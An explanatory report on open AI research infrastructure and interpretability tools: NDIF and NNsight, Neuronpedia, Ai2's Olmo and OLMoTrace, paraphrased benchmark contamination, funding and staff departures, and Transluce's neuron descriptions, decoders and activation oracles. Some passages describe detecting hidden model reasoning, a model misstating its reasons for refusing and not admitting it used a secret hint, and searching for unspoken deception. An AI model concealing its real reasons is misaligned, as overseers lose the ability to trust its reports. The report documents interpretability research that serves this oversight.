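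This comparison is irrelevant to most researchers because they don't have the server, which in these tests had four NVIDIA H100 chips. Petals, a network of volunteers' computers that each run part of a model, is a fairer comparison. NDIF and Petals were about equally fast at simply returning a model's answer. NDIF was much faster for patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer for editing and back.

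People who share a server also have to wait for one another's requests. The researchers simulated 1 to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. Response times became less predictable as the number of users grew, and the typical response time rose roughly in line with that number because the server handled requests one at a time. The researchers planned to process several users' requests together.

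### Models and studies on NDIF

In June 2026, NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready. It listed Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm", so users probably have to wait for NDIF to load them. These models are far larger than those in most of the papers that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed. But the NSF promised researchers "cutting-edge" models when it announced its grant. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025, so by late 2026 they no longer qualify.

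The service is free, but users of the NSF-funded computers need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to *The Fabric*, NDIF's page about the project. Researchers with neither can run NNsight on their own hardware. People who don't program can use Workbench, a website for running experiments on NDIF's models.

NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight. This shows that the software is popular, but not how many of the studies needed the shared computers, since NNsight can also run a small model on a laptop. ARBOR, a project that grew directly out of NDIF, studies reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of thought before they answer. David Bau, the Northeastern professor who directs NDIF, started ARBOR because laboratories were repeating each other's basic work on every new model. Participants discuss their research on public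 message boards, where early topics included deceptive behaviour and how a model checks its own steps and backtracks. Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models* reports that more than 30 people had taken part by the time it was published. The aim was to turn the discussions into papers, so the number of participants is not yet much evidence of results.

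Neuronpedia has also used NNsight to run Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). NNsight also let the circuit-tracing software work with many more models. A new demonstration on the site, made with Anthropic, compares ordinary Llama 70B with a version whose activations can't move too far from those of a helpful assistant. The restricted version gives fewer harmful and flattering answers, although its makers say users can still break it.

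By August 2026 Neuronpedia had written its own engine for all its main services. Lin (2026) gives speed as one reason in *Introducing*. In one test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the engine was about seven times faster than the standard software for running open models and gave the same output. A publicly funded library had helped a small charitable project offer larger models, and the project later outgrew it. Lin's team has released the new engine too, so NDIF and others can use it.

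### Small grants and a federal award

Neuronpedia is funded by small grants and donations. The January 2025 version of its terms of use lists Decode Research, not Neuronpedia LLC, as the site's builder and operator, and Ashgro as the fiscal sponsor. According to the terms, Neuronpedia has no plans to make money. Its supporters include Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, a website where donors choose projects and discuss them publicly.

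In one application on Manifund, Decode asked for money to produce pages and labels for 40 million features of Google's Gemma 2 models, and said it would spend all of it on computing. The application was so brief that Austin Chen, who helps run the site, asked for more detail. Lin replied that he had worried about revealing things Google DeepMind might want to keep private, then agreed that funders should have more transparency and added the information. No harm came of it, but it shows that a nonprofit can keep a company's secrets out of courtesy, without a contract or payment.

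According to Manifund, Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, gave another grant, of $6,800, for SAELens, Decode's software for training sparse autoencoders, and related projects. In his comment in Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Nanda praises Lin's engineering but regrets that Curt Tigges, the team's main member with a research background, had left. David Chanin was about to fill the gap. A team this small can lose most of a particular skill when one person leaves, and a grant for a single task doesn't pay anyone to stay.

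NDIF's main support is the $9 million NSF award, which the agency commits in stages. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* shows that NSF had committed $1.6 million at the start and a total of $6.2 million by August 2025, with about $2.8 million of the announced amount still to be committed. The award runs until the end of April 2028 and has paid for a team of software engineers, a training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges, and software that the engineers can maintain for years. Decode could hardly plan on that scale with grants of a few thousand dollars.

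NDIF is vulnerable because one government agency, the NSF, can end it. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half. There was no sign of a direct effect on NDIF by that August, when its award was still active and the amount committed had only grown, but the remaining instalments depend on the NSF's future budgets. NDIF also relies on the Delta computers at the University of Illinois, which are federally funded too, so cuts there could stop the service even if NDIF kept its own grant.

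Bau's research group also has private support. Longterm Wiki's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research* records a two-year grant of $1,095,017 from Open Philanthropy, made in the same month as the NSF award. The grant would help keep researchers employed if federal money stopped, but it is much too small to replace the award. It also means that the public facility and the small charitable project share a major donor.

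Both projects have published their code, so neither would disappear completely if its funding ended. Other people could copy Neuronpedia's data and keep it readable at modest cost, but steering and remote experiments would stop until somebody else paid for the GPUs.

### Closed models

Neither project gives researchers access to the internals of a closed model. Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* said at the project's start that NDIF's users would not have direct access to ChatGPT or Gemini. Neuronpedia displays attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Anthropic made them for its own paper. Visitors can explore those graphs but can't make one for a new prompt, so they can study only the examples Anthropic chose.

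In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) argues that closed models severely limit scientific progress. He and his colleagues designed NDIF partly to address this problem. A company could run the software on its own servers, keep its model's weights secret and return only the results of approved experiments. Bau describes this as technically feasible and encourages companies to try it.

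Companies have reason to hesitate before sharing model internals, because detailed activations could help a competitor imitate a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that the same transparency could also help people exploit the model's weaknesses. A company could reduce both risks by limiting who sends experiments and what they get back, but it would then be deciding which outsiders may study its model and how closely.

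## Ai2: fully open models and the loss of a steady funder

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trains the Olmo language models and publishes them with their training data, code, test results and intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can study them without a company's permission. Ai2 is a 501(c)(3) charity and had about 200 staff in March 2026, more than ten times as many as EleutherAI.

EleutherAI built Pythia purely for experiments, but Ai2 has also tried to make Olmo a good general-purpose model. Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, said on Ai2's blog that Olmo and related projects show a lab can be open and still operate at the frontier. But Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo until June 2026, wrote in *Farewell Ai2*, on Interconnects, that the models were obviously far from the frontier, even for their size. Lambert's view is easier to believe, since he was describing his own work.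 The gap may not matter much for research, as long as a model is good enough to show the behaviour researchers want to study.

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that trust should come from evidence that outsiders can examine, not from a developer's assurances. It cites researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins who asked whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs match the information they actually rely on. Access to the training data makes those cutoffs much easier to check.

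Ai2 relies on a company, Hugging Face, to host all this. In August 2026 Hugging Face agreed to roughly triple Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes, as Ai2 (2026) announced in its newsletter. That is more than 2,000 times the size of the Pile.

### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that finds passages in a model's training data that match its reply word for word. Ai2 first offered it with three of its own models, but it can work with any model whose training data is available. According to HKUST Library, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

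Suppose a model writes "Penguins cannot fly but swim fast". One document in the training data contains "birds that cannot fly but swim", and another contains "dolphins swim fast". For each word in the reply, the tool finds the longest run of words that starts there and also occurs in the data. The run starting at "cannot" is "cannot fly but swim". The run starting at "fly" is "fly but swim", which the tool discards because it lies inside the longer match. The run starting at "swim" is "swim fast".

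In a real reply, many ordinary phrases would match some document, so the tool keeps only long and unusual matches. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with a standard formula that favours documents sharing the reply's rarer words. It then merges overlapping matches and shades them by relevance. In this example, the user would see "cannot fly but swim fast" as one highlighted passage, with both documents beside it.

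The search is fast because Ai2 has built an index in advance, called infini-gram, which lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it. To find a phrase, the search compares it with the text at the middle of the list, rules out the half that can't contain it, and repeats with the other half. Narrowing 4.6 trillion positions to one takes about 42 steps.

The work grows with L log N, where L is the length of the reply and N is the size of the data, while a naive search for every possible phrase grows with L²N. For a reply of 200 tokens and an N of 4.6 trillion, the first takes roughly 200 × 42 = 8,400 steps and the naive search takes 40,000 × 4.6 trillion, or about 180 million billion.

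A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the model's answer. Anthropic had studied how its model Claude adds 36 and 59, and attributed the answer to calculations inside the model. Ai2 then found the same sum with its answer, 95, several times in its own training data. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, suggested that a model might just be repeating an answer it had seen before. That is possible, but the match shows only that the model had a chance to memorise the answer. A researcher could test this with similar sums that never occur in the data. If the model gets those right too, it can evidently add. The match is even weaker evidence about Claude, because Anthropic keeps its training data secret.

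OLMoTrace can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and reports that it outperformed a competing method on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it trailed by about 30 to 45 points on a 100-point score for ranking the true source near the top. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many other programs. A paraphrase would cause the same problem in ordinary text.

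*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on a model's moral judgments in several languages. Of the words that matched training text, 86 percent were in the model's reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in the decision itself. The decision's share may be small only because the decisions were short. The researchers found little copying overall, so they had no matching passage to examine for most of the output.

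### Paraphrased test questions in Olmo's data

Developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and try to keep those questions out of the training data. Their filters mostly check for identical wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded versions of benchmark questions.

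One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, is to write a function that turns a list of lists into a single list. The researchers found a program in the training data that does the same job with different variable names and a different method. A model that learns from this program can solve the task, but a filter that compares wording won't detect the match.

The researchers searched a random 1 percent of Olmo 3's earlier training data and all of the data for its post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They used a language model to convert each passage and test question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they took the 100 closest passages from each of five datasets and used a second model to judge whether any of them posed the same problem.

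They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP question and for 75.9 percent of the questions from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. They call these figures lower bounds because they didn't search everything and the judge missed some duplicates that people had identified. But a question counts as duplicated if even one of its several hundred candidates passes, so a few mistaken approvals could raise the total considerably. A stronger model rechecked the approved pairs, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

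The usual filters caught few of these duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced Ai2's filtering, it removed 5.8 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1 percent of the MBPP duplicates. No method they tried, including those published by OpenAI and Anthropic, removed more than 6.5 percent.

They also found that one of Olmo's training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which Ai2 had reported results. Ai2 has since fixed the mistake.

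To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 further on reworded questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model hadn't trained on. Training on passages with similar subjects but different problems made almost no difference. The model trained on reworded questions did no better on a separate set of detective puzzles, which suggests that it had learned the style of one test rather than reasoning in general. This comparison is weak, however, because Olmo scored close to chance on those puzzles, which may have been too hard to show any improvement.

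The researchers estimate that only about 4 in 10,000 items in real training data are duplicates of this kind. Even at that rate, reworded questions raised scores on unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points, both in Olmo 3 and in two generations of the Chinese model Qwen.

These results don't show how much Olmo's published scores are inflated. The researchers found no MuSR duplicates in the data they searched, so they generated the ones used in the experiment. Real duplicates of MBPP questions are very common, but training on reworded questions added 2 points on those questions and 7 on the others. Some of the duplicates are also standard exercises for programming students, and it isn't clear that training a model on them is cheating.

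The study's training experiments need only a model's weights, so the researchers could repeat them with Qwen, whose training data is secret. But they could search Ai2's training data only because Ai2 had published it. Developers that keep their data secret may have the same problem or a worse one, but outsiders can't search that data to document it. Ai2's openness therefore exposes it to criticism that its competitors avoid.

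### From Paul Allen's money to proposals

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014 and funded it through his company Vulcan. His estate continued the funding after his death. Ali Farhadi became chief executive in July 2023. He is a computer vision researcher who had co-founded an Ai2 spin-off that Apple bought.

Ai2 gained a second large source of funding in 2025, when the NSF and Nvidia agreed to support a five-year, $152 million project to build open AI models for scientific research. That is about 17 times the NSF's award for NDIF. About $30 million a year is a large sum for a nonprofit lab, but for-profit companies spend billions a year on computing for the largest models. In Ai2's announcement, the NSF's acting head said the investment would help secure American leadership in science and technology. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, since people need chips to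 run them.

The Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation set up on instructions Allen left, launched publicly in August 2025 with $3.1 billion and is now Ai2's main backer. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that the fund was replacing its general annual support for Ai2 with grants for specific proposals, and that future grants were expected to favour practical uses of AI over building open models.

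Ai2 announced on March 12, 2026 that Farhadi was leaving. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, also left. Later that month GeekWire reported that both were joining Microsoft's AI organisation under Mustafa Suleyman, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's models for images and text. Hajishirzi was also one of the lead researchers on the NSF and Nvidia project.

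Ai2 attributed its leadership change to the cost of large models. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale and that this was "really hard" inside a nonprofit. The board had to consider whether keeping up with the technology giants was a good use of donations. Hilf said that all the work planned for 2026 was fully funded and that the NSF and Nvidia project would continue. Clark said that Ai2 had the people to carry on, and he didn't mention the fund in a long interview in May.

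The fund's spokesperson confirmed much less, saying that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy. The report of a move to proposals, and the claim that the move had contributed to the departures, came from people GeekWire did not name. Farhadi wrote that Microsoft offered the chance to do more than a frontier lab could do alone.

These accounts are compatible. If large models cost more than donors will pay, researchers who want to build them have a reason to leave, whether the board or the fund sets that limit. The board and the fund also aren't fully separate, since Jody Allen, Paul Allen's sister, sits on Ai2's board. The timing fits the unnamed sources' account. Hilf said in March that he and Farhadi had been discussing the move for about six months, so their talks began within weeks of the fund's launch. This evidence is circumstantial,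 and Microsoft's computing budget might have attracted the same people anyway.

Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that after Olmo 3's release in November 2025 it was clear that changes were coming, and that he never got another big post-training project started at Ai2. He didn't blame the fund, and he said Ai2 still had plenty of resources for important research.

If the unnamed sources are right, Ai2 can no longer count on the fund for money each year to spend on whatever it considers important, though no one has reported that the fund has stopped supporting it. This matters particularly for Olmo. A grant for a conservation tool can specify a result in advance, but Ai2 could not have promised a funder that outsiders would use Olmo's data to find flaws in benchmarks.

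### Ai2 since the departures

Ai2 has continued to release open models, and Clark described them in May as fundamental to its work. He also listed AI for scientific discovery, robotics and the environment as priorities. According to AI Engineer, Clark was still interim chief executive after Lambert left in June, and by August Ai2 was reporting more than 50 million downloads of its models and datasets since spring 2024.

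On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They share a design and come with checkpoints from throughout training. Ai2 presents Olmicro as a successor to Pythia, because language models have changed a great deal since 2023. The next day Ai2 released a research agent with 4 billion parameters, which its *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes as fully open.

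Both releases are much smaller than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2. This could mean Ai2 is giving up on large models, but small ones are also cheaper and more convenient for the experiments Olmicro is meant for. The models from the NSF and Nvidia project will be better evidence.

New outside money has gone to applied work. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and another $1.8 million in cloud credits in November. Ai2 will use the gift to turn NeuralGCM, Google's AI weather model, into an open tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead. It plans to add the ocean to the model, make it more reliable in a warmer world and publish the training code. The gift makes an AI developer one of Ai2's funders, although the climate project gives Ai2 little reason to evaluate Google's language models.

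Some projects combine open models with applied science. Ai2's job advertisement *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* describes a plan to adapt models such as Olmo to data on individual brain cells, beginning with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers will test whether a model that also learns from biological text does better than one trained only on molecular data. A funder that wants practical results could support work like this and also pay for some research on the models.

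### Trillium Labs

After leaving Ai2, Lambert started a nonprofit, Trillium Labs, to keep working on open post-training. Post-training includes teaching a model from example answers, from people's preferences between answers, and from tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems. Lambert and his colleagues at Ai2 named the last method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

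Post-training has become a much larger part of building a model. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing rose from 5 to 55 percent between early 2024 and late 2026, while the share for initial training on text fell from 67 to 7 percent. Lambert warns that full-scale post-training is becoming too expensive for most researchers, as initial training had by 2023. When he left Ai2, he thought fully open methods were about as far behind the companies' methods as they had ever been.

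Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, lists questions he thinks researchers have neglected: how developers give a model its personality and how this affects safety and trust, how to build open practice environments for models, how to predict the results of large training runs from smaller ones, and how several models work together. He had written earlier that he was most excited by medium-sized open models trained for specific tasks, which could do some of the work of the largest models at a much lower price.

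This aim is more modest than matching the companies, but Lambert says keeping post-training accessible will take a lot of funding. In his November post about the new lab, he names no donors and gives no budget. If Trillium is a public charity, its first Form 990 should eventually show its income, though not necessarily its donors.

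## Transluce: tools for reading and changing a model's internal state

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024 with a letter saying that tools for examining AI models must be scalable and open. They must be scalable because nobody can read megabytes of activations by hand or try every possible prompt, and open so that outsiders can check the methods and use them in their own evaluations. NDIF lets researchers run their own experiments on large models, but they still have to decide what to look for and interpret what they find. Transluce wants AI systems to do much of that work.

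The letter compares a person studying a model to an explorer in a vast cavern, with teams of AI agents mapping the passages. Transluce's main bet is that the amount of data inside a model can become an advantage, because the AI systems that explain the model can train on it. If that works, explanations will improve with more computing power, without more human labour. The risk is that people don't fully understand the systems producing the explanations either.

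Schwettmann had already tried a version of this at MIT, where she co-led the MAIA project. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes MAIA as an agent that proposes inputs for a neuron, examines the activations and plans further experiments.

At its launch, Transluce presented a pipeline for describing neurons, an interface called Monitor for inspecting and changing them, and an agent that searches for prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. The founders hoped to combine these tools so that a user could search for conversations in which features related to deception are active but the model's answer shows no sign of deception.

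### Describing every neuron in Llama

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave each neuron two descriptions, one for strongly positive activations and one for strongly negative activations, because the two can have different meanings. For example, one neuron is strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra" and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

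The pipeline begins with a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, divided into three equal parts for writing descriptions of neurons, choosing between those descriptions and testing the results. For each neuron, it collects the passages with the most extreme activations. A language model called the explainer receives 10 to 20 of these passages, with the words that most activate the neuron highlighted, and proposes a description. The pipeline repeats this step 25 times with different sets of passages.

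Another model, the simulator, then has to predict the neuron's activations from each description. It works on 25 new passages, of which 20 have very strong activations and five are random. For every token, it predicts a number from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²].

Here aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

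Suppose a neuron's activations on "The report is due Friday" are (0, 0, 0, 8, 2). From the description "deadlines", the simulator predicts (0, 0, 0, 6, 4). Both lists have an average of 2, so the differences from the average are (−2, −2, −2, 6, 0) and (−2, −2, −2, 4, 2). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives 36, and the squares add up to 48 and 32. The score is therefore

r = 36 / √(48 × 32) = 0.92.

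The simulator might predict (0, 6, 0, 2, 2) from the description "office paperwork". The products then add up to 0, so the score is 0 and the pipeline keeps "deadlines".

The real candidates can differ just as much. For one neuron in Llama's last layer, the explainer suggested both mentions of stability or reliability, which scored 0.08, and word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. Someone who saw only a few passages might well have accepted the description about stability.

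Generating many candidate descriptions takes a lot of compute, and each additional one improves the results less. Choi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then trained it to produce the best-scoring ones directly. Without this training, it needed about 150 attempts to match the trained version's results with 50. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, possibly because its descriptions became less varied.

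The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron, about half what an outside user of EleutherAI's pipeline paid per feature.

### How good the descriptions are

Choi and colleagues compared the automated descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons with descriptions by a human expert who co-wrote the report. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for the expert's, and scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. The expert could check the score and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer produced 25. The comparison shows that the pipeline can outscore a few minutes of expert work, but it doesn't show that the pipeline's descriptions are better than the best a person could write.

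The simulator may also have been biased towards the automated descriptions, since the researchers had trained it on similar ones. When they repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama 70B model as the simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automated descriptions still had a small advantage, scoring higher on 65 neurons.

Speed is a much clearer advantage. The expert took 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, a person would need about 55,000 hours to write both descriptions for every neuron in Llama.

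The comparison with GPT-4 is less direct. In an earlier OpenAI project, GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 scored 0.151 on average, but Choi and colleagues point out that the two projects' scores aren't comparable because they used different models and texts. In their own pipeline, they tested OpenAI's method of presenting passages as a list of tokens with their activations. It produced lower scores than highlighting the active words, even with the ordinary Llama 70B as the simulator. This supports Transluce's choice to highlight words, but it doesn't test GPT-4's descriptions.

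A description can score well even if it names the right word but misses its context. EleutherAI gives the example of a description that mentions only "stop" for a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Transluce uses five random passages to penalise broad descriptions, but few random passages contain "stop", so they would rarely expose this error.

The descriptions also cover only the strongest activations. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a neuron affected an answer while its activation was much weaker. Its label might not apply in those cases, so it could mislead a user trying to understand a conversation even if it accurately described the passages it was based on.

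In line with its own demand for openness, Transluce published the descriptions. Its download page also offers the weights of an explainer and a simulator, so other groups can describe neurons in other models without paying OpenAI for each description.

### Monitor and the number 9.11

A list of nearly a million neuron descriptions isn't much help to someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer, so Monitor shows the neurons that are active in a conversation and groups those with similar descriptions. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. GPT-4o-mini shortens each description, and another model turns it into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The software groups descriptions whose numbers are similar, and GPT-4o-mini then writes a title for each group, but nothing checks these titles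 against the neurons' activations.

Transluce demonstrated Monitor on a mistake that was common among language models at the time. When a user asked which is larger, 9.8 or 9.11, Llama chose 9.11. Monitor showed groups of active neurons with labels about the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so a model that treated the numbers as dates or verses could rank 9.11 as larger. After Transluce's researchers suppressed neurons in these groups, Llama answered correctly.

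This is better evidence than a list of active neurons because it shows that the suppressed neurons contributed to the wrong answer, at least for this prompt. In a comment on Transluce's letter, the reader who got Llama to count the r's in "berry" said that correction followed a similar pattern.

This result doesn't prove that Llama confused decimals with Bible verses. Choi and colleagues report that the "bible" neurons are also active on text unrelated to the Bible. The label might describe only the most extreme activations of neurons that respond more generally to pairs of numbers. The question also has only two plausible answers, so almost any disturbance could switch Llama's answer.

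A researcher could run the usual control of suppressing unrelated neurons, and also repeat the intervention on many pairs of numbers. The pairs should include some that Llama already gets right, such as 9.8 and 9.3. If suppressing the "bible" neurons corrects the mistakes and doesn't change the right answers, the explanation becomes much more convincing.

Dasdan and colleagues used Monitor's labels to study 54 moral prompts, including 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. About 5 percent of the neurons they recorded had labels related to ethics, and this share hardly varied between types of prompt. But when they ordered the neurons by activation, the first one with an ethics label was typically third in the trolley problems and ninth in the other prompts. Some of the most active neurons had labels related to the setting, such as levers.

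The researchers didn't change any activations or check individual labels, and they kept only one answer per prompt. They rightly warn that a small share of ethics labels doesn't mean ethics plays a small part in the answer, because neurons with other labels could carry out moral reasoning. Their study lists neurons for other researchers to test, but it doesn't yet explain Llama's judgments.

### Circuits made of neurons

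Both the descriptions and Monitor treat single neurons as meaningful units. Many researchers trained sparse autoencoders because they doubted that neurons were meaningful on their own. Choi and colleagues had used neurons partly to avoid the cost of that training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support for using neurons. Transluce first published this work in November 2025.

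A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for its behaviour on a particular task. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, Llama should prefer "are" to "is". They measured m, the difference between the model's scores for the two words. They then set every neuron outside the proposed circuit to its average activation and measured m again. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

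faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with the whole model − m with no neurons).

"No neurons" means that all of them are set to their averages. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with no neurons and 4.6 with only the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.9. The researchers also tested the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the rest unchanged. If the circuit is complete, the preference for the right verb should disappear.

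The researchers chose the neurons by comparing pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent". Each neuron's score was the change in its activation multiplied by the estimated effect of each unit of change on m. If an activation rises by 3 and each unit adds an estimated 0.2 to m, the score is 0.6. They kept the neurons with the highest scores. They made the estimates using a simplified copy of the model's calculations, but ran the final tests on the original model.

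About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, counting a neuron once for each word at which it mattered. These circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Much of the improvement came from measuring activations before the layer mixes them together. Earlier comparisons used the mixed output, which needed circuits about 100 times as large and so made neurons look much less useful than they are.

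Arora and colleagues also repeated the state-capital example from Anthropic's circuit tracing. They found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

If these results hold more widely, researchers can study a new model without first training a sparse autoencoder for it, and can avoid the errors a sparse autoencoder makes when it rebuilds activations. But verb agreement is a simple task with an obvious right answer. A behaviour such as deception may involve many more neurons, and it is harder to write pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the model is deceptive.

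Researchers at the company Goodfire have since reached similar conclusions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons have concise descriptions and predictable activity. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the positive and negative sides of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but warns that it isn't directly comparable with earlier, much lower figures.

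### Training a model to answer questions

Even with perfect labels, a user would still have to work out what the neurons do together, and a model's answer may depend on hundreds of them. Transluce's later tools are meant to skip this step. They take a model's activations and a question in ordinary English, and answer the question.

This requires training data with known answers. Transluce's *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (November 2025) examines what a model assumes about the person it is talking to. Its dataset, SynthSys, covers 80 characteristics, such as employment and marital status. Each conversation includes a hint that the user doesn't see. In one conversation, the hint is that the user is a woman, and she then asks for help with brain fog.

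Llama answers several questions about each conversation, and the dataset includes the conversation only if the answers consistently fit the hint. Researchers then train a decoder, a copy of Llama with a small set of extra weights, to identify the assumption. The decoder is given the activations from the user's message but never the hint. Since a question about brain fog doesn't reveal a person's gender, the decoder can do better than guessing only by finding the information in the activations.

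Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, added a step that makes the answers easier to check. An encoder first reduces the activations at each token to a short list of concepts. It calculates

a′ = E × TopK(Wa + b),

where a is the list of activations. W and b turn it into 32,768 concept strengths, TopK sets all but the 16 largest to zero, and E turns the result back into a form the decoder can use. The decoder sees only these concepts and the question. The encoder never sees the question, so it can't tailor the list to a particular answer.

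The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder on passages of web text, each divided into three pieces of 16 tokens. Llama processed the first two pieces, and the encoder extracted concepts from its activations on the second. The decoder then predicted the third. Its penalty for each token was −log p, where p is the probability it had given to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. The encoder could reduce the penalty only by passing on useful information about the text.

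This method needs no human labels, but in a run on 72 million tokens, almost a third of the concepts stopped appearing. Huang and colleagues added a training rule that moves unused concepts toward activations they nearly match, which kept more than 90 percent of concepts in use. The concepts also became little easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens. With enough data, ordinary sparse autoencoders that allowed 50 active features did better.

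The researchers next trained the decoder on 78 of the 80 characteristics in SynthSys and tested it on gender and age. With at least 36 million tokens of earlier training, it did about as well as a decoder that received all the activations. Reducing the activations to a few concepts therefore had little effect on accuracy in this task, although it lowered performance on some more complex ones.

Huang and colleagues found that the decoder could reveal when Llama had used a secret hint, even though asking Llama directly didn't. When Llama refused a harmful request, it usually gave the user's safety as its reason, while the decoder's answer was legal liability. Concepts labelled with "liability" were active, which supports the decoder's answer, but they could be active because harmful requests often appear beside legal warnings. A researcher could test the explanation by suppressing those concepts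 and seeing whether Llama still refuses. Huang and colleagues call this kind of use of the decoder speculative.

The concept list makes errors easier to trace, but it depends on labels from the 2024 pipeline, and some of these are hard to connect with the answer. In one conversation that hinted the user was male, the relevant concepts had labels about the names Jeff and Luis. These concepts may well help the decoder identify a man, but a person reading the labels would have to guess why.

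### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer all kinds of questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a test in which researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it, then asked the oracle to identify the word from the model's activations. The test is easy to score because the researchers chose the word.

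An oracle doesn't have to reduce the activations to a few concepts, so it can use more of the information in them, but it doesn't give people a list of concepts to inspect. Transluce moved to this approach in *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, published in August 2026. A trillion parameters is 125 times as many as the Llama model in its first tools had.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the training recipe for a smaller oracle, based on Qwen3.6-27B. The oracle is a copy of the model with a small set of extra weights. It receives activations from every layer of the model under study, and each set goes into the matching layer of the oracle. Training takes 4,500 steps with 64 examples each, or 288,000 examples in total. They have four purposes:

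| Task | Share of training |
|---|---|
| Identify what the model assumes about its user | 37.5% |
| Predict the context of web text | 37.5% |
| Predict the model's response | 20% |
| Predict the next step of its written reasoning | 5% |

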